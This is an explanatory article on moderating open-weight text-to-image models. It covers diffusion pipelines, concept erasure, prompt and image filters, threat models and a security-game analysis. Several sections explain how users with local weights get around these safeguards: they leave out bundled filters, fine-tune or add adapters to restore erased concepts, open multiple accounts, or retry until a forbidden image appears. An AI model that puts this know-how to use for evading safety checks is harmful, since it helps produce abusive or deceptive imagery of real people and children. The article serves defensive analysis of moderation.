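# Moderating open text-to-image models when the user controls generation

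## How an open text-to-image model produces an image

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most widely used ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps to form the picture. Some developers sell access to their models only as an online service. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model at home. Later releases followed the example of Stable Diffusion, which first appeared in 2022. By late 2026, open-weight models could produce a picture in seconds on a gaming graphics card.

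Moderating an open text-to-image model means preventing people from using it to make certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people or a fake photograph of a landmark on fire. One common defence is query auditing, which checks prompts, finished images or a user's request history and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Another is concept erasure, which edits the model's parameters so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. Both act on the inference pipeline, the components that turn a prompt into a picture, and both work only if the checks or edited parameters stay in place.

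### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion's design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Training the strongest pixel-based diffusion models of the time often took hundreds of days of work by a single processor. To avoid running diffusion on every pixel, the paper uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder expands a latent back into a picture. All the denoising happens on the latent.

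Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, also publishes Diffusers, a software library for running them. The Diffusers tutorial *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* follows the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" through Stable Diffusion. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a dictionary supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The text encoder, another neural network, then recomputes these vectors in context, so the vector for "horse" partly reflects the astronaut riding it. Stable Diffusion borrows its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Newer models often use a general language model instead. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, uses Mistral Small, which helps it follow long prompts with many clauses, according to the University of Virginia's *image generation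 guide*.

Next, the software generates random noise. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the noise fills a 64 by 64 grid, because the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight. The noise is determined by a single number, the seed, and doesn't depend on the prompt. A user who repeats the seed, prompt and settings on the same machine will normally get the same image.

The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the number of the current step and the vectors from the text encoder, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. For each position in the latent, such a layer computes how relevant each of the prompt's vectors is and mixes in information from them in those proportions. A small routine called the scheduler uses the noise estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the network. The tutorial repeats this 25 times.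 In each round it runs the network both on the astronaut prompt and on an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

This technique is called classifier-free guidance. The user sets the scale $s$, here 7.5, and a larger value makes the image match the prompt more closely.

After the last round, the decoder turns the latent into a 512-by-512 picture in a single pass. Some pipelines end with a filter, a classifier that scores the picture and withholds it if the score is too high; Stable Diffusion came with one.

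### What training teaches, and what one step does

The network learns to estimate noise from an exercise that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, devised for pixels and Rombach and colleagues carried over to latents. Training takes a picture with its caption, compresses the picture to a latent $z_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, draws noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

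$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so a high $t$ means nearly pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step and the encoded caption $c$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average squared error of its estimate as small as possible:

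$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Because $z_t$ is a known mixture of noise and picture, an estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean picture. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimizing the error in the noise also minimizes the error in the implied clean picture. At any given step the two errors differ only by a fixed factor, $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$. Ho and colleagues also tried predicting the clean picture directly, but got worse images early in their experiments. To estimate noise well across millions of captioned pictures, the network has to encode what pictures with such captions look like. Its parameters contain no separate entry for "horse" that an editor could delete, which is a large part of why concept erasure is difficult.

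In the original procedure of Ho and colleagues, with the prompt added, one denoising step computes

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t\, n$$

where $\alpha_t$ is slightly below 1, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, and $n$ is fresh noise. Their schedule has 1,000 steps. At the noisiest of them, the first in generation, the formula subtracts about 2% of the estimated noise, enlarges what remains by about 1%, and adds new noise at roughly a seventh of the original strength. The caution has a reason. At that stage countless pictures fit what little signal there is, and the implied clean picture is a blur. Each step leaves a latent from which the next estimate can be a little sharper.

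Later schedulers take far fewer, larger steps. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concept erasure, describes a common one called DDIM. At each step, DDIM computes the clean image implied by the estimated noise, then mixes that same noise back in at the next, lower level, without adding new randomness.

Many recent models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity: the direction and speed at which the latent should move between noise and picture. On the simplest path, a straight line $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 (picture) to 1 (noise), the correct velocity is $\epsilon - z_0$, and the loss becomes

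$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Generation starts at $t=1$ and moves the latent back along the predicted velocity in short time steps. The loop around the network is nearly the same as in a diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues treat both families as one process, in which a learned update is applied repeatedly to noise. They used this view to build an erasure method, which they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a flow-matching model. One exception to this scheme is Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights appeared in November 2026 and which builds a picture token by token, as a language model generates text, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*.

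### Files on the disk and the code around them

Nearly everything described so far reaches the user as ordinary files. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, posted on Hugging Face by the user ybelkada as *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, takes up 5.48 GB and has separate folders for the tokenizer, text encoder, denoising network, scheduler and safety filter. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a 57.7 GB download with folders for the tokenizer, text encoder, denoising network, scheduler and autoencoder, but none for a safety filter.

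Such a download is mostly trained weights, but the scheduler has none. It is a published formula with some settings. A short program joins the parts. In Hugging Face's tutorial, the whole denoising loop for Stable Diffusion, including guidance, takes eight lines of Python. The library packages these lines so that most users never see them, but the user can read and change them like any other text file. The tutorial swaps one scheduler for another to show how easy it is.

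Memory used to limit who could run large models at home. The text encoder and denoising network of a large model can together need around 30 GB, more than most home graphics cards have. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* shows how to reduce this by storing each parameter in fewer bits and moving idle parts of the model out of the card's memory. With both methods, Qwen-Image runs in about 12.5 GB.

Developers have also made the models themselves smaller. FLUX 3 Image Klein, which Black Forest Labs released in October 2026, has 5.6 billion parameters in its image generator. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the model's most compact builds run on cards with 8 GB of memory and, in a version trained to need only 16 steps, produce a one-megapixel picture in under nine seconds on a mid-range card. In the company's evaluations, the model ranked first among open-weight models,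 ahead of Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion parameters) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image 2.1 produces a picture in less than 30 seconds on an older high-end card, the RTX 3090. Qwen also distributes a faster version, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, on a page that includes five lines of code to load and run it.

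Black Forest Labs made its comparison before the Chinese developer MiniMax released H3-Image in November. H3-Image makes pictures of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in under ten seconds, and MiniMax says it follows prompts better than other open-weight models. It is also much larger, with 33.1 billion parameters in the denoising network alone, according to Caijing's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026).

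### The same pipeline, hosted and local

Black Forest Labs and MiniMax each give away a model that they also offer as a paid online service. The difference between the two matters much more for moderation than for the computation, which is much the same either way. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* says that running a pipeline from a local disk differs only in that users must download the weights first.

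| Step | Hosted service | Local installation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Travels to the operator, who can read, store, rewrite or refuse it | Stays on the user's machine |
| Text encoding and starting noise | The operator picks the encoder and decides which settings users may change | The user controls every setting, including the seed |
| Denoising | Runs on the operator's copy of the weights | Runs on the user's copy, with any changes the user has made |
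| Decoding and filtering | The operator can inspect the picture before sending it | The picture goes straight to the user, and a filter runs only if the user leaves it in |
| Afterwards | The operator can keep records and close an account | The publisher learns nothing |

Operators often use these powers for reasons unrelated to safety. For instance, the Black Forest Labs service includes "prompt upsampling", which expands a user's prompt before generating the image.

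The operator of a model may not be its developer. Caijing reported that MiniMax worked with several cloud companies to have H3-Image running on their platforms from the first day. A cloud company that offers the model as a service can check prompts and pictures, but MiniMax doesn't see them unless the cloud company chooses to share them. MiniMax also doesn't see what a hobbyist generates on a home computer.

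### Embeddings, adapters and fine-tuning

Users of open models usually customize the published version to draw a new building, their own dog or a particular style. Three kinds of add-on let them do this.

The smallest is a Textual Inversion embedding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *THEMIS*, take as their example Intempo, a building in Spain that Stable Diffusion cannot draw because its training data lacked it. A creator collects a few photographs of the building and invents a new word, written $S^*$, whose vector $v$ starts out meaningless. Training then runs the usual noise exercise on the photographs with captions such as "a photo of $S^*$". It leaves every parameter of the model frozen and adjusts only $v$:

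$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoded caption with $v$ standing in for the new word. The search ends at a vector that makes the unchanged model draw something very close to Intempo. Anyone who adds it to the dictionary of their own copy can then ask for a painting of $S^*$, or for $S^*$ on fire. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 such an embedding takes about 30 KB, the size of a short text document. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the more than 5 GB of a model retrained with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject by changing its weights. People share and sell embeddings on sites such as Civitai. The embedding contains no drawing ability of its own and needs a base model, the general model to which the user attaches it. It will also work with altered versions of that model, provided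 they keep a compatible text encoder.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes the network itself. A layer of the network is essentially a large table of numbers $W$, and the adapter adds a correction to it, giving $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ is a short, wide one. For a layer with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, $W$ holds nine million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 96,000, about 1% as many. Training changes only these numbers, so it is fast and takes little computing power, and the user can attach or detach the adapter afterward. Because an adapter changes how the network responds, it can add styles and subjects that no single new word would bring out.

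Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new pictures and may change any parameter. It produces a complete new model as large as the original. Wu and colleagues call its cost prohibitive for ordinary users. That is truer of full fine-tuning than of adapters, which publishers now actively support. Black Forest Labs released a version of FLUX 3 Image Klein specifically for further training, and popular tools could make adapters for it from the day of its release.

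### Where someone could intervene

Anyone who wants to prevent a certain picture can act on the training data, the weights, the running pipeline or the finished image. Only the developer can act on the training data, by removing pictures of a concept so that the weights never encode it. Outsiders can seldom check whether the developer has done this. *i1*, a paper that presents a 3-billion-parameter model with fully open data and code, criticizes the developers of leading open-weight models for not disclosing their training data.

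The developer can also edit the weights after training and before release. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish edits that retrain the network gradually from edits that calculate new values for selected layers in one step. Both kinds of edit are saved in the model file, so they take effect without extra software. The user can then edit the file with the same fine-tuning methods.

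While the pipeline runs, a defender can screen the prompt, alter the text vectors, or push each noise estimate away from a concept, much as guidance pushes it towards the prompt. These measures do not change the weights and must run for every image, so they depend on whoever operates the pipeline. A classifier can then check the finished image, and the operator can embed a hidden watermark that helps investigators find its source. Kim and Qi call watermarking and other forensic tools reactive because they help only after someone has made the image and perhaps spread it.

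## What control over generation means, and what each threat model assumes

Arguments about moderating image models often depend on who "controls" generation, but writers use the word for several different abilities. Wu and colleagues hold that query auditing and concept erasure both "assume that the defender can manipulate the generation process", either to examine the prompt or to modify the model. This is clearly true of auditing, since a filter can only stop prompts or images that pass through it. Their example of query auditing, a method by Schramowski and colleagues, steers the noise estimates during generation rather than inspecting prompts, but it also has to be part of the generation pipeline to work.

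The statement fits erasure less well, because an edit saved in the file needs no access to anyone's computer afterward. Erasure fails when the user edits the file again or runs a different one. In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, an earlier version of the same work, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that a malicious user can download an unedited copy of Stable Diffusion.

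### Four powers

A defender may have up to four separate powers over generation. The first is to intercept requests, by checking the prompt or the finished image and then changing or refusing it. The second is to choose which weights run. The third is to prevent anyone else from changing those weights through further training. The fourth is to identify users, which lets the defender link a user's requests over time and enforce bans.

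A hosted service can have all four. In ChatGPT's image service, as OpenAI described it in September 2026, the system refuses some requests before they reach the image generator. A separate safety model then checks all the text and pictures going into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI chooses the weights and keeps them on its servers. To identify users, it can ask for a government-issued ID and a selfie, and it lets each person verify only one account or organization. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, developers may have to complete this kind of verification before using the image models.

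A provider may have some of these powers without the others. A website that generates pictures for anonymous visitors can refuse a prompt, but it can't easily tell when the same person comes back. To download the open-weight model from the page Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, people must agree to share their contact information. The company can then learn who downloaded the weights, if the details they gave are accurate, but it can't see the pictures they make at home.

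A host can replace its model's weights the same day it discovers a flaw, but a publisher of open weights chooses them only once per release. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that other people can modify the company's open models and run them without its oversight, and that nobody can fully withdraw the copies if someone finds a vulnerability after release. The company can publish a better version, but users can keep the old one.

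These distinctions separate run-time control from release-time control. Run-time control is the defender's power to see, alter or refuse a request while the model is running. A defender who has it usually also chooses the weights and keeps them unchanged, since everything happens on the same machines. Release-time control is the defender's power to choose what is in a file before publishing it. It lets the defender choose the weights once, but not keep them unchanged or ensure that people run that file instead of another. Query auditing needs run-time control. Release-time control is enough for concept erasure and training-data filtering to take effect, but not for them to last.

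Neither definition includes identifying the user. Identification matters mostly because it supports run-time control, since a refusal does little to stop someone who can start again under a new name.

### What four threat models assume

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what the defender can do about it. Equally good results for two defences may not be comparable if one was tested against an attacker with far fewer options. Zheng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) each set out a threat model for users who run models themselves. The last of these papers, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, examines whether removing pictures of children from the training data prevents a model from being used to generate such material. The table compares the three threat models with that of a hosted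 service.

| Threat model | Intercept a request | Choose the weights that run | Keep them unchanged | Identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes, and can replace them at any time | Yes | Yes, if it checks identity |
| Open weights, user only writes prompts (Zheng and colleagues) | No | Once, before release | Assumed | At most, who downloaded the file |
| Open weights, user adapts the model (Creţu and colleagues) | No | Once, before release | No | At most, who downloaded the file |
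| Published embedding, user supplies the base model (Wu and colleagues) | No | No, only the numbers in the embedding | No | At most, who downloaded the file |

In their November 2026 paper on an erasure method, Zheng and colleagues assume that the defender can act only by editing the model's parameters before release. The attacker runs the model on a private machine and can leave out any filter or steering code. The attacker can also hide a request in a harmless context or rephrase it, including in ways the defender did not anticipate, but does not change the parameters. The paper excludes fine-tuning after release because retraining can in principle restore whatever the defender removed.

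This threat model assumes an odd attacker, who can take apart the software around a model but never modifies the model itself. Lack of means can't be the reason, since publishers now release models specifically for further training. The assumption is still useful because it fits a person who installs a ready-made program and types prompts into it. It also isolates the basic question of whether the erasure worked at all, because a concept that returns when the user rephrases the request was never erased. A good result under this threat model shows that an edited model resists users who don't modify it.

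Companies test in much the same way. Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test them and competing open models with nearly 4,000 prompts, some accompanied by pictures, meant to elicit sexual images of real people and of children. The company's five models showed less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open-weight models. The tests could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or low-rank adapters, though the company expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power that such attacks would require.

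Creţu and colleagues do not assume that the parameters stay fixed. They distinguish black-box access, where a user can only send prompts and receive pictures, from white-box access, where the user has the parameters. An attacker with white-box access can simply write prompts, which they call direct misuse, and can also choose the starting noise, which Zheng and colleagues' attacker does not do. The attacker can also adapt the model before generating pictures. Personalizing a model to one subject takes three to ten pictures, and both personalization and efficient fine-tuning usually take less than an hour on a small graphics processor. With tutorials and one-click web services, this requires much less skill than it once did.

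Whether a defender should plan for this attacker depends on who the likely attackers are. Creţu and colleagues argue that people who seek child sexual abuse material already break the law, use sophisticated tools to find and distribute it, and are likely to share costs. It makes no sense to assume they will stop at an ordinary user's limits. The prompts-only assumption is more plausible for someone idly trying to make a fake photograph of a landmark on fire, but both kinds of user have access to the same open model.

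The defender has even less control over a published embedding. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the defender is the embedding's creator, who neither trained the base model nor runs it. The user can download an unrestricted base model, write any prompt, and skip moderation altogether because of "his full control over the T2I [text-to-image] model and generation process". The creator decides only what numbers go into the embedding, and the user can try to alter those too. Wu and colleagues therefore train restrictions into the embedding itself.

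One of the two assumptions their threat model makes in the creator's favour is that the creator knows which base model people will use. This is fairly safe for the model's version, because embeddings have 768 dimensions for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,024 for version 2.1, and Civitai lists the matching model for each embedding. The 2023 version of the work made the stronger assumption that the creator knows the base model's structure and weights. But models that accept embeddings with the same number of dimensions can have different weights, and people may use an embedding with a customized model that its creator never tested.

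The other assumption is that users cannot make their own embedding, because they lack either the pictures or the skill to train one. Whether they can get the pictures depends on the subject. Anyone can collect photographs of the Eiffel Tower, and a user who trains a new embedding from them avoids every restriction in the published one. Pictures of an artist's unpublished character are much harder to get. The assumption that users lack the skill is less plausible now, given the one-click services that Creţu and colleagues describe.

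### The security game

The comparison so far covers what an attacker can do. Creţu and colleagues also ask how long an attack would take, using a "security game" modelled on those in cryptography. In such a game, researchers define exactly what counts as a win for the attacker and then measure the attacker's chance of winning.

They describe an adversary as $\mathcal{A}(T,P,Z)$, a choice of three things. $T$ is the adaptation method, which covers the technique, the training pictures and the random seed for training. $P$ is a distribution over prompts, meaning a set of prompts with the chance of using each, and $Z$ is a distribution over starting noise. Someone who leaves the model alone uses the identity function $T_{\text{id}}$, which returns the model as it was. The game also needs a labelling function $L$, which records the properties of a picture that the adversary cares about, and the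 labels $\bar{l}$ that the adversary wants. For a fake news photograph, $L$ might record whether a picture shows the landmark, whether the landmark is on fire, and whether the result looks like a photograph. One round against a model $M$ runs as follows:

1. Adapt the model: $M' = T(M)$.
2. Draw a prompt and starting noise: $(p,z) \sim (P,Z)$.
3. Generate a picture: $x = M'(p,z)$.
4. Label the picture. The adversary wins if $L(x) = \bar{l}$.

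A user with the weights can choose $T$, $P$ and $Z$ freely. A user of a hosted service normally chooses only $P$, while $T$ is the identity and $Z$ is the service's ordinary random noise.

Ideally a secure model would be one against which no adversary can ever win. Creţu and colleagues explain why nobody can establish that. Existing theory is too weak to prove it, and testing it would mean trying every prompt with every possible starting noise. They therefore ask for difficulty instead. Let $r$ be the chance that one picture from the adapted model is a win. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one win in $n$ tries is $1-(1-r)^n$. Let $Q_\alpha$ be the smallest $n$ for which

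$$1-(1-r)^n \geq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the level of certainty that the adversary wants. Solving for $n$ gives

$$Q_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

with the brackets meaning "round up". If adaptation takes time $t_1$ and making and judging one picture takes time $t_2$, a model is secure against this adversary when

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \geq t_{\max}$$

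The developer chooses $t_{\max}$; Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example. They set $\alpha$ to 0.95.

Suppose an edited model still draws the landmark on fire in one picture out of five, so $r = 0.2$. The chance of at least one success is 94.5% after 13 pictures, just short of the target, and 95.6% after 14, so $Q = 14$. If a better edit lowers $r$ to 0.02, $Q$ rises to 149. For small $r$, $Q \approx 3/r$, so if success becomes ten times rarer, the user has to generate about ten times as many pictures.

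The same arithmetic applies to the protection success rate used by Wu and colleagues. This is the share of pictures from a censored prompt that human raters judge not to show what the prompt asked for. For a user who keeps sending such prompts, the rate equals $1-r$. The times below assume that each picture takes ten seconds to make and judge.

| Chance of success per picture ($r$) | Protection success rate | Pictures needed ($Q$) | Time |
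|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 14 | 2 minutes |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 0.02 | 98% | 149 | 25 minutes |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 8 hours |

A patient user can get past a 98% protection rate in less than half an hour. At the same speed, holding someone off for 20 years would require a success chance of about one in 21 million per image. An evaluator could hardly confirm such a low rate, because being 95% sure of it would require generating some 63 million images without a single success. The attacker would need the same number of images, since the same formula applies to both.

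### Why open and closed models need different defences

The inequality has two terms, and an attacker will choose the route that makes their sum smallest. Suppose an open model has an almost perfect edit, so that prompting alone would take 20 years. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. If fine-tuning raises the chance of success to 0.2, the attacker needs 16 minutes of training plus a little over 2 minutes of generation, and making the edit more resistant to prompts would not increase that total.

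This is why Creţu and colleagues want $t_1$ to be close to $t_{\max}$ for open models, so that adapting the model successfully takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. They say training Stable Diffusion 1 took tens of thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Sixteen minutes is less than a ten-thousandth of that.

On a closed model without fine-tuning, the attacker cannot adapt anything, so $t_1$ is zero and only $t_2 \times Q$ remains. The defender therefore needs a very large $Q$. A host can increase $Q$ in ways a publisher cannot. Suppose the model produces the forbidden picture one time in five and the host's filter catches 95% of those pictures. The filter lowers the user's chance per try from 0.2 to 0.01 and raises $Q$ from 14 to 299.

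Identification then limits the number of tries. If the host closes an account after ten blocked pictures, and the filter's misses are independent of one another, the user has a 40% chance of getting one forbidden picture before losing the account. With five accounts, the chance rises to 92%. Creţu and colleagues mention using multiple accounts to get more queries, which a limit of one verified account per person makes harder.

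The game's formula treats every try as independent, with a fixed chance of success, but real users learn from failures and change their prompts. It also leaves out the time spent searching for good prompts or collecting training pictures. The game judges one adversary at a time, so a model that passes has withstood only the methods someone thought to try. Creţu and colleagues say that a small $Q$ is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but that a large $Q$ may not show that it is adequate, because determined people can pool computing power and may be in no hurry. The argument about open models still holds, because these objections make the attacker's position look better or leave it unchanged, except that if suitable training pictures are hard to obtain, the 16 minutes understate the effort adaptation takes.

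### Hosted fine-tuning and local programs with filters

Products that combine features of hosted and local generation are a good test of whether the four powers describe control better than the model's location does.

Adobe's Firefly Custom Models lets customers fine-tune a hosted image model. According to Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, the user uploads 10 to 30 pictures, chooses whether the model should learn a style or a character, and can edit the captions. Training takes from 30 minutes to a couple of hours. In the security game, the user now controls part of $T$, because they supply the data while Adobe fixes the technique. Creţu and colleagues allow for this case, noting that when a provider sells adaptation as a service, even a black-box user can choose among the methods it offers.

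Adobe runs the custom model on its own servers, however, and never gives the user the file. According to its security fact sheet for business customers, Adobe (2025), the service stores the changes made by training, called "delta weights", and combines them with the base model each time someone generates a picture. Users must sign in, and the service checks that they have permission to use that model. Adobe thus shares the choice of weights with its customers but can still intercept requests and identify who sent them. It can also intervene when the training pictures pass through its servers. The fact sheet mentions a virus scan at that point, and a host could also examine what the pictures show.

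Fine-tuning of this kind may undo an erasure in the base model, just as it may on a home computer. But the customized model still sits behind the host's checks, so the host can rely on auditing instead of erasure, if it is willing to do the auditing. The one-click services that Creţu and colleagues describe will personalize a model to a particular individual, and an operator of such a service can have all four powers without using any of them to prevent misuse. If the service runs someone else's open model, that model's publisher has none of these powers. A threat model therefore has to specify who the defender is as well as where the model runs.

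Microsoft Paint's Cocreator feature generates pictures on the user's own computer, using a built-in AI processor, and sets no limit on how many. But it works only when the user is signed in and online, because the content filter runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft collects the prompts along with identifiers for the user and the device, but does not store the pictures. Repeated attempts to make harmful content may lead to automatic suspension, which is permanent in severe cases.

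Microsoft therefore has run-time control over a model that runs on somebody else's machine. This control lasts as long as the program needs the online service to generate images. If a user extracted the weights and ran them in other software, Microsoft would be in the same position as a publisher of open weights. Control over generation depends on whether the user can get the picture without the defender's component.

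By that test, a filter packaged with open weights gives its publisher no run-time control. The files for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] include filters that can check inputs and outputs for sexual content and for material that infringes intellectual property. For a related model, FLUX.2 [pro], the company's own online service runs similar filters on machines the company controls. The licence for the downloadable version requires users to apply filters or review images by hand, and the company says it may approach known deployers at random to check. It can't check on hobbyists it doesn't know about.

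The same model's download page also shows how to save memory on a home graphics card by sending the prompt to a text encoder on Hugging Face's servers, which return the encoded vectors to the user's computer for denoising. Hugging Face could in principle read the prompt, link it to an account through the access token sent with the request, and refuse to encode it, even though it never receives the picture. But users can also download the text encoder and run it at home if they have enough memory.

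## Auditing prompts and images requires control while the model runs

One form of query auditing is a prompt filter, which reads the user's words before the model generates an image. The simplest kind looks for words on a banned list, and a more flexible kind uses a classifier trained on examples. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) chose to filter text in *DiffGuard* partly because they expected a short prompt to take less computation to process than an image, and partly because one text filter can serve any model that takes prompts, including video generators. Another form, a filter on text embeddings, works one stage later, on the vectors that the text encoder produces. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so this filter can treat "a tower in flames" and "a tower on fire" alike even if nobody listed "flames" as a banned word.

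An image classifier scores the finished picture, so it can catch content that wasn't in the prompt. Reviewing an account's history can reveal patterns that no single request shows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a review for biological risks, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse and the company suspends some of the accounts involved.

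Guidance away from a concept, as in Safe Latent Diffusion, does not inspect or refuse requests. Wu and colleagues cite Safe Latent Diffusion as "query audit" in one part of their paper but correctly describe it in another as influencing the generation procedure.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion steers a picture

To the two noise estimates that classifier-free guidance compares, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third, $\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}$, which the network computes from a written list of things the picture should not contain. Each step then uses

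$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The correction $\gamma$ points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it moves the picture away. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for every number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}|) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

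(The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its explanation that a larger scale $s_S$ sets more of the weights to 1 fits only a minimum.) The threshold $\lambda$ determines how much of the latent the method changes. A warm-up period and a momentum term limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The method makes no correction during the warm-up, so that the overall composition can form. The momentum term then strengthens the correction wherever successive steps push in the same direction.

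To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and generated ten pictures from each. Two classifiers flagged 39% of plain Stable Diffusion's pictures as inappropriate. The strongest version of the method reduced this to 9%, and the classifiers' false alarms could account for most of that 9%. Simply using the unwanted concepts as a negative prompt in place of the empty prompt reduced it to 18%.

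Safe Latent Diffusion does much less against people who openly ask for sexual content. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that directly describe the desired content, generating two images from each and counting a prompt as successful if either image showed that content. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the success rate from 74% to 18% for violence, but only from 98% to 87% for pornography.

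Removing $\gamma$ from the formula leaves ordinary guidance, so whoever runs the pipeline can switch the method off. Wu and colleagues' point about control therefore applies to this method as much as to a filter.

### The argument, and the premise that fails at home

Auditing can restrain a determined user if three premises hold:

1. Every request, or the picture made from it, passes through the check.
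2. The user cannot remove the check or get the picture by a route around it.
3. A detection has consequences, so that the user cannot simply try again forever.

Research on filters usually builds the first two into its threat model. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the adversary is a client of a deployed model who can send prompts and receive pictures. To make the test harder, it also gives the adversary an identical local copy, including the filter, for preparing attacks. The paper considers this realistic because the components are public. But a real attacker with a working copy of the model would have little reason to return to the filtered service, because they could just keep the pictures they generated locally.

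The second premise fails on a home computer. If the user leaves out the filter, the first fails too. The third fails even if the user keeps the filter, because a local filter can withhold an image but nobody is notified, so a user who gets a blank image can simply try again.

A small calculation shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose each attempt gives the user a forbidden picture with chance $r$, and leads to a detection that closes the account with chance $d$. Otherwise nothing happens and the user tries again. To succeed on attempt $k+1$, the user must first get through $k$ attempts with neither result, so the chance of ever succeeding is

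$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-r-d)^k\, r = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

With $r = 0.02$ and $d = 0.5$, the user's chance is $0.02/0.52$, or about 4%, and the contest lasts about two attempts on average. If $d$ is only 0.05, the user's chance rises to 29%. If $d = 0$, a user who keeps trying is certain to succeed for any $r$ above zero.

A host that blocks pictures but never closes an account is also in the position of $d = 0$, so a patient user still gets the picture. Leniency has a price as well. If the host closes an account only after $m$ detections, the chance becomes

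$$P_m = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{r+d}\right)^m$$

which for ten detections is 32% instead of 4%. The same formula covers a user who opens ten accounts and loses each at the first detection. Like the security game, it treats attempts as independent, and so also leaves out what a host can learn from the pattern of a user's requests.

### Stable Diffusion's bundled filter

Stability AI announced a version of Stable Diffusion for researchers on August 10, 2022, and released the model to everyone 12 days later. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the developers added the safety filter only three days before the public release. The filter had no documentation, so Rando and colleagues studied the code to learn how it worked.

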